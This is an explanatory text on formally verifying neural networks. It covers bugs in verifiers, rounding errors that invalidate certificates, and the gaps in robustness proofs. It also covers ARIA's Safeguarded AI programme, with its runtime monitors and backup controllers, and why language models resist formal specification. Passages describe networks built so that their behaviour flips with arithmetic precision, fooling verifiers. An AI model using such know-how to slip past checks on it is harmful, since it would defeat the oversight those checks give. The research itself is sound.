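A barrier of this kind must only guarantee that some permitted action keeps the system safe at each state, so it does not depend on one particular controller. A filter can then replace unsafe actions. Checking every possible action would be impossible, but for many machines the control enters the equations of motion linearly. The best action then lies at a corner of the permitted set, as the tutorial by Li and colleagues points out. For a vehicle with two controls, each with a lower and an upper limit, α,β-CROWN has to compare only four actions at each state.

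## What a certificate leaves unproved

A certificate proves that one mathematical function has one stated property. A system with a certificate can still be unsafe, because the verifier may contain an error, the property may leave out the failures that matter, or the system may run under conditions that the proof did not assume. Nobody can yet produce a useful certificate for the largest networks.

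### Errors in the verifier

A wrong formula in a verifier is especially harmful during training, because the weights can settle at values for which the formula gives a wrong bound. Suppose a programmer forgets the l in the numerator of CROWN's upper line, u(z − l)/(u − l). In the two-neuron network y = a(h₁ + h₂), where l = −2 and u = 2, the line becomes z/2 instead of z/2 + 1, and the computed upper bound on y becomes a instead of 3a. If y must not exceed 2.5, the bound term in the loss is zero for every a up to 2.5, although y can reach 5 when a = 2.5. A final check that uses the same code computes the same wrong bound.

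Leading verifiers have contained errors. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to violate robustness at chosen points that strong attacks do not find, which gave them 206 properties they knew to be false. α,β-CROWN and another verifier, NeuralSAT, each wrongly certified 10 of them when splitting on neurons, and a 2023 version of the verifier Marabou wrongly certified 29. The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from auto_LiRPA, the library both use to compute bounds, which handled averaging layers as if their windows always lay side by side, without overlaps or gaps. Its developers have fixed this. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to an external solver.

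Such errors can go unnoticed when no other tool can refute the result. In the 2023 verification competition, Marabou reported proofs for every question about a set of vision transformers, and the organisers found only later that the results were unsound. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) therefore included SoundnessBench questions, all of which have counterexamples, so any reported proof probably indicates a bug.

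Tests like these can find errors but cannot rule them out. *ConstraintFlow* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2024) provides a small programming language for writing bounding methods and automatically checks that they are sound. The developer specifies how each type of operation turns the bounds on its inputs into bounds on its output. DeepPoly takes 13 lines, compared with thousands of lines of C in an existing implementation. A solver then searches for a case where the input bounds hold but the output bounds fail. For the faulty ReLU line, it could return l = −2, u = 2 and z = 2, where the ReLU gives 2 and the line gives 1. If no such case exists for any operation, every bound built from these operations is sound.

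Backward substitution needs an extra step because the number of substitutions depends on the network. The developer supplies a condition that should always hold, such as that the expression for a lower bound never exceeds the neuron's value. The solver checks that the condition holds at the start and that one more substitution preserves it. By induction, it holds after any number of substitutions.

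The 2024 version took a few minutes and covered networks of limited size. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents its successor, ProveSound, which covers networks with any number of layers, each with millions of weights. ProveSound verified the formulas of IBP, DeepPoly, CROWN and DeepZ, among others. The language attaches bounds to one neuron at a time, so it seems unable to express PRIMA's joint constraints.

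ProveSound checks formulas, not the libraries that implement them, so it could miss an error like the one in auto_LiRPA. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) reduces this risk by compiling ConstraintFlow descriptions into code that runs on whole layers at once, so no one has to translate them by hand. Automatic checking also makes it safer to invent new formulas. In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025), a language model proposes formulas, and a solver returns counterexamples until it can prove a formula sound.

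### Rounding in the deployed network

Most verifiers prove statements about exact real numbers, but computers round. In single precision, computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. Reordering the sum as 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives the correct answer, 1. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that verifiers that neglect rounding can certify networks that are not robust.

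Careful verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, but their proofs still cover only the network as computed in exact arithmetic. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built digit classifiers whose behaviour depends on the precision or order of the arithmetic. One classified 98.11% of the test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at another. All eight verifiers they tested, including DeepPoly, β-CROWN and MN-BaB, missed the change in behaviour that depended on precision.

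*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests how much rounding matters by searching for false certificates from a verifier that models networks in exact arithmetic. On three ordinary image classifiers, the search found none at the usual perturbation sizes, only at sizes of about two millionths or less. Murray then altered the weights to magnify rounding errors while barely changing what the networks compute in exact arithmetic. After this change, the search refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates on MNIST and 7.9% of those on CIFAR-10 at the usual sizes. Rounding therefore seems a small risk for developers who train their own image classifiers, but a serious one for those who verify weights from an untrusted source.

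Murray's remedy applies to certificates based on a Lipschitz constant K, a limit on how fast the gap between two scores can change. As with SortNet, the winning class needs a large enough lead, here more than Kε for changes of size ε. Murray raises this to

Kε + δ,

where δ bounds the effect of rounding at the input and at every permitted change to it. The check takes milliseconds and costs few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements before deployment recover most of the loss. The proof assistant Rocq has checked the theory, but the program that applies it is ordinary unverified Python.

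For interval bounds, Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier's guarantees hold for the deployed network if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding and order of operations as the network. The verifier can match the order only if it is fixed, and parallel hardware often changes it from run to run. If a network is trained with a bound in the loss only until that bound is exactly zero, rounding error can invalidate the guarantee, so the loss should include a margin larger than that error.

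The verifier may also check a different network from the one in use. Developers usually export a trained network to another file format before verifying it, and the conversion can change details such as how a layer pads the edges of an image. The proof may then not hold for the original network. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) uses one definition of the network for training, running and verification, all inside the proof assistant Lean. Lean also checks certificates from CROWN-style verifiers. The fast GPU code remains outside the proof, so users still have to trust it.

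### What a robustness certificate leaves out

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. Their main objection builds on the fact that a certificate for a new image proves that the classifier's answer is stable, not that it is correct. An attacker may already have produced the image. A classifier that gives every image the same label would receive a certificate for every image.

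Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a stop sign until a classifier labels it as a speed limit sign. If the altered photograph lies well inside the "speed limit" region, a verifier can correctly certify that small changes to it will not change the label, even though the label is wrong.

The permitted changes are also narrow. Moving a handwritten digit one pixel to the side can turn black pixels white, which far exceeds the usual per-pixel limit of 0.3, yet the digit looks the same to a person. Rotations cause similar problems. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help an attacker by showing where not to search, so they recommend giving access only to trusted users. They worry most that the word "guarantee" will lead organisations to neglect other protection.

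Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection is better than none, but think the false sense of security is likely to outweigh the benefit. Certificates still have one advantage over other defences. If the original input is clean and its label is correct, they rule out every attack within the permitted changes, including attacks nobody has invented. A system can also pass inputs that lack a certificate to a person.

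The objection about wrong answers applies less to rules that cover a region of inputs. Property 3 for ACAS Xu explicitly excludes the dangerous answer, so the proof does not depend on whether the network was right at some starting point. The guarantee still assumes that the sensors report the other aircraft's position correctly.

### When the model of the world is wrong

A controller's proof holds for equations of motion that the developer wrote down or learned from data. In the earlier one-variable system, x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.1u_t, the controller u = −x multiplies x by 0.9 at each step, so a state that starts between −1 and 1 stays in that region and tends to 0. If a steady wind also adds 0.2 to x at every step, the system moves from x = 1 to 1.1, outside the proved region, and eventually settles at 2. The proof is still correct for the original equation, but that equation does not include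 the wind.

The usual solution, as with Lyapunov functions, is to include the disturbance in the proof. For any push between −0.1 and 0.1, the next state from anywhere in the region is at most 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 in size, so the system stays inside. But the proof no longer shows that the state approaches 0, because a constant push of 0.1 moves it towards 1. It also doesn't show that the real wind stays within the limit. The same problem arises when the equations are uncertain. Wu and colleagues, for instance, proved safety for a neural network that models a vehicle's motion, so their proof applies to the vehicle only as far as the model is accurate.

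This dependence on a model is central to Safeguarded AI, a research programme of the British funding agency ARIA. In the programme's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) argues that a rule about a network's inputs and outputs is enough to define robustness "but not any physical kind of safety". Physical safety depends on what happens after the network acts. The thesis therefore calls for a mathematical model of the network's surroundings that people can inspect, and a limit on the probability of harm within that model. An AI system would then search for a proof that the limit holds, and a simple, trusted program would check it. The thesis lists bound propagation among the usable kinds of certificate, along with barrier functions and branch and bound.

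Dalrymple also allows for the model being wrong. A monitor compares incoming data with the model's assumptions while the system runs, and a more cautious backup controller takes over when verification of the main one fails. In the wind example, the monitor could raise an alarm whenever the state differs from the predicted 0.9x by more than 0.1. But a push of 0.2 at x = 1 carries the system outside the proved region before the alarm comes, so that region has to lie well inside the one that is actually safe.

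The machine learning part of the 2024 plan was close to large-scale verifier-in-the-loop training. It would have adapted advanced AI models into controllers that are easy to verify. In November 2025 the programme cancelled the selection of a team for this work. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the required abilities anyway.

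Version 2.0 of the thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* of May 2026, makes the change permanent. It moves £18 million from machine learning to tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. It also says that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only with such checks in place has become less likely, and shifts its focus to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The new list of certificates no longer names bound propagation, but it keeps abstract interpretation, the broader family to which DeepPoly belongs. The reasons given for the change have little to do with whether verified training works, so the change is weak evidence against the method.

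Ammann expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, people will still have to trust the specifications and assumptions, and the programme is designing ways for people to examine them. A proof checker can establish that a conclusion follows from a model of the wind, but somebody still has to measure the wind to check that the model is accurate.

### Larger networks and longer inputs

CNN7, the network used for most of the best image results, has about 17 million weights in its CIFAR-10 version and seems to be among the largest networks trained on interval bounds. Murray notes that recent work has used Lipschitz constants to certify models with billions of parameters. That method scales better because it computes one constant for the whole network in advance. But the constant only bounds how quickly outputs change, so it cannot replace bound propagation for a rule like property 3.

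Cullen and colleagues blame the time and memory that bound propagation requires. This is true of CROWN, but interval bounds need little of either. The bigger problem with interval bounds is looseness, which Xie and Alanwar (2026) measured on small text classifiers in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*. For very small input changes, interval bounds overstated the possible drop in the winning class's lead by a factor of 508 to 178,000 after ordinary training, and by a factor of about 2 after certified training. Certified training can therefore remove most of the looseness, at least in two-layer networks.

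Transformers, the networks behind most language models, are harder to verify because their attention layers multiply numbers that both depend on the input. If x lies between −1 and 1, then x·x lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic treats the two factors as independent and gives −1 to 1. An attention layer adds up many such products and then compares the results across the whole text. α,β-CROWN can handle small vision transformers, like the ones in SoundnessBench. According to Xie and Alanwar, existing transformer verifiers work only for inputs of a given length.

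Recurrent networks read a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and keep a summary of fixed size. Xie and Alanwar asked when interval bounds on this summary remain useful however long the text is. In models such as Mamba and minGRU, each number h in the summary changes by

h_t = a_t·h_{t−1} + u_t,

where a_t lies between 0 and 1 and u_t comes from the new token. Suppose a_t is always 0.9 and u_t is uncertain by 0.1 in either direction. The uncertainty r in h then becomes 0.9r + 0.1 at each step, which approaches 1 and never exceeds it. Other designs behave worse. If the update rotates the summary, the boxes can grow without limit, as they did for the rotating controller. Xie and Alanwar avoided this by using discs instead of boxes. In two older designs, LSTM and GRU, interval bounds could certify nothing about a changed token 128 or more places back.

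Certified training on short texts can hide a problem that appears on longer ones. If a_t is 0.9999 and u_t is uncertain by 0.0001, the summary's uncertainty approaches 1 as the text gets longer, but it is only about 0.05 after 512 tokens. Training on 512-token texts can therefore reduce the loss by making the summary change more slowly, without making the model robust on long texts. To address this, Xie and Alanwar include a bound for texts of unlimited length in the loss.

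The test used film reviews, each placed after some number of copies of a fixed passage, and let an attacker replace any word with a listed synonym. With the new loss term and a limit on how slowly the summary may change, minGRU-type models classified 83.7% of the unaltered reviews correctly. For 72.2% of the reviews, they had a certificate covering every possible number of copies. Mamba did less well, and two of its three training runs ended with an accuracy below 78%.

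This is the first sign that certified training can cover inputs of unlimited length, but the guarantee is narrow. The method certified no reviews when the preceding text could be any sequence of words from a list of eight. The models with the limit kept no detectable trace of a review after 4,096 further tokens, so part of their robustness may come from forgetting. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, and the networks are tiny compared with a general language model.

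### Why nobody can write the property for a language model

Even an unlimited verifier would need a precise property to prove. In the radar example, the property is an inequality between two scores over a rectangle of speeds and angles. The synonym rule for film reviews is also precise, because the permitted replacements are listed and the answer is one of two labels. A general language model has neither a simple set of inputs nor a simple test of its outputs.

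Verifiers already cover infinitely many inputs at once, so the number of possible prompts is not itself an obstacle, but the relevant prompts are difficult to describe. Requests for help with a burglary, for example, do not form a box or a polyhedron in the space of inputs, and people can phrase such a request in countless ways or spread it over several innocent-looking questions. A robustness property around known examples would cover only small changes to those examples.

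The output is harder still, because whether an explanation of how locks work is harmful depends on who reads it and what they do next. A classifier could be trained to recognise harmful outputs, and a verifier could in principle prove that the language model only produces outputs the classifier accepts. But the proof would not rule out harmful outputs that the classifier accepts by mistake. If the language model also runs programs or sends messages, the property has to cover the effects of those actions, which requires a model of other computers and people. Dalrymple's programme aimed to build tools for writing such models, but for power grids, supply chains and other systems whose behaviour experts already understand fairly well.

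Developers test language models on finite sets of prompts and ask skilled people to provoke bad behaviour. As Dalrymple points out, these tests can reveal a problem but give little assurance when they find none.

Verifying a language model's output is more practical than verifying the model. Dalrymple's leading idea in late 2025 was a firewall with a machine-checked proof, to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. Engineers can state which traffic a firewall must block, and an AI system can write both the program and its proof. If a trusted checker accepts the proof, nobody has to trust the AI system that wrote it. But the guarantee covers only the firewall, not anything else the AI system does.
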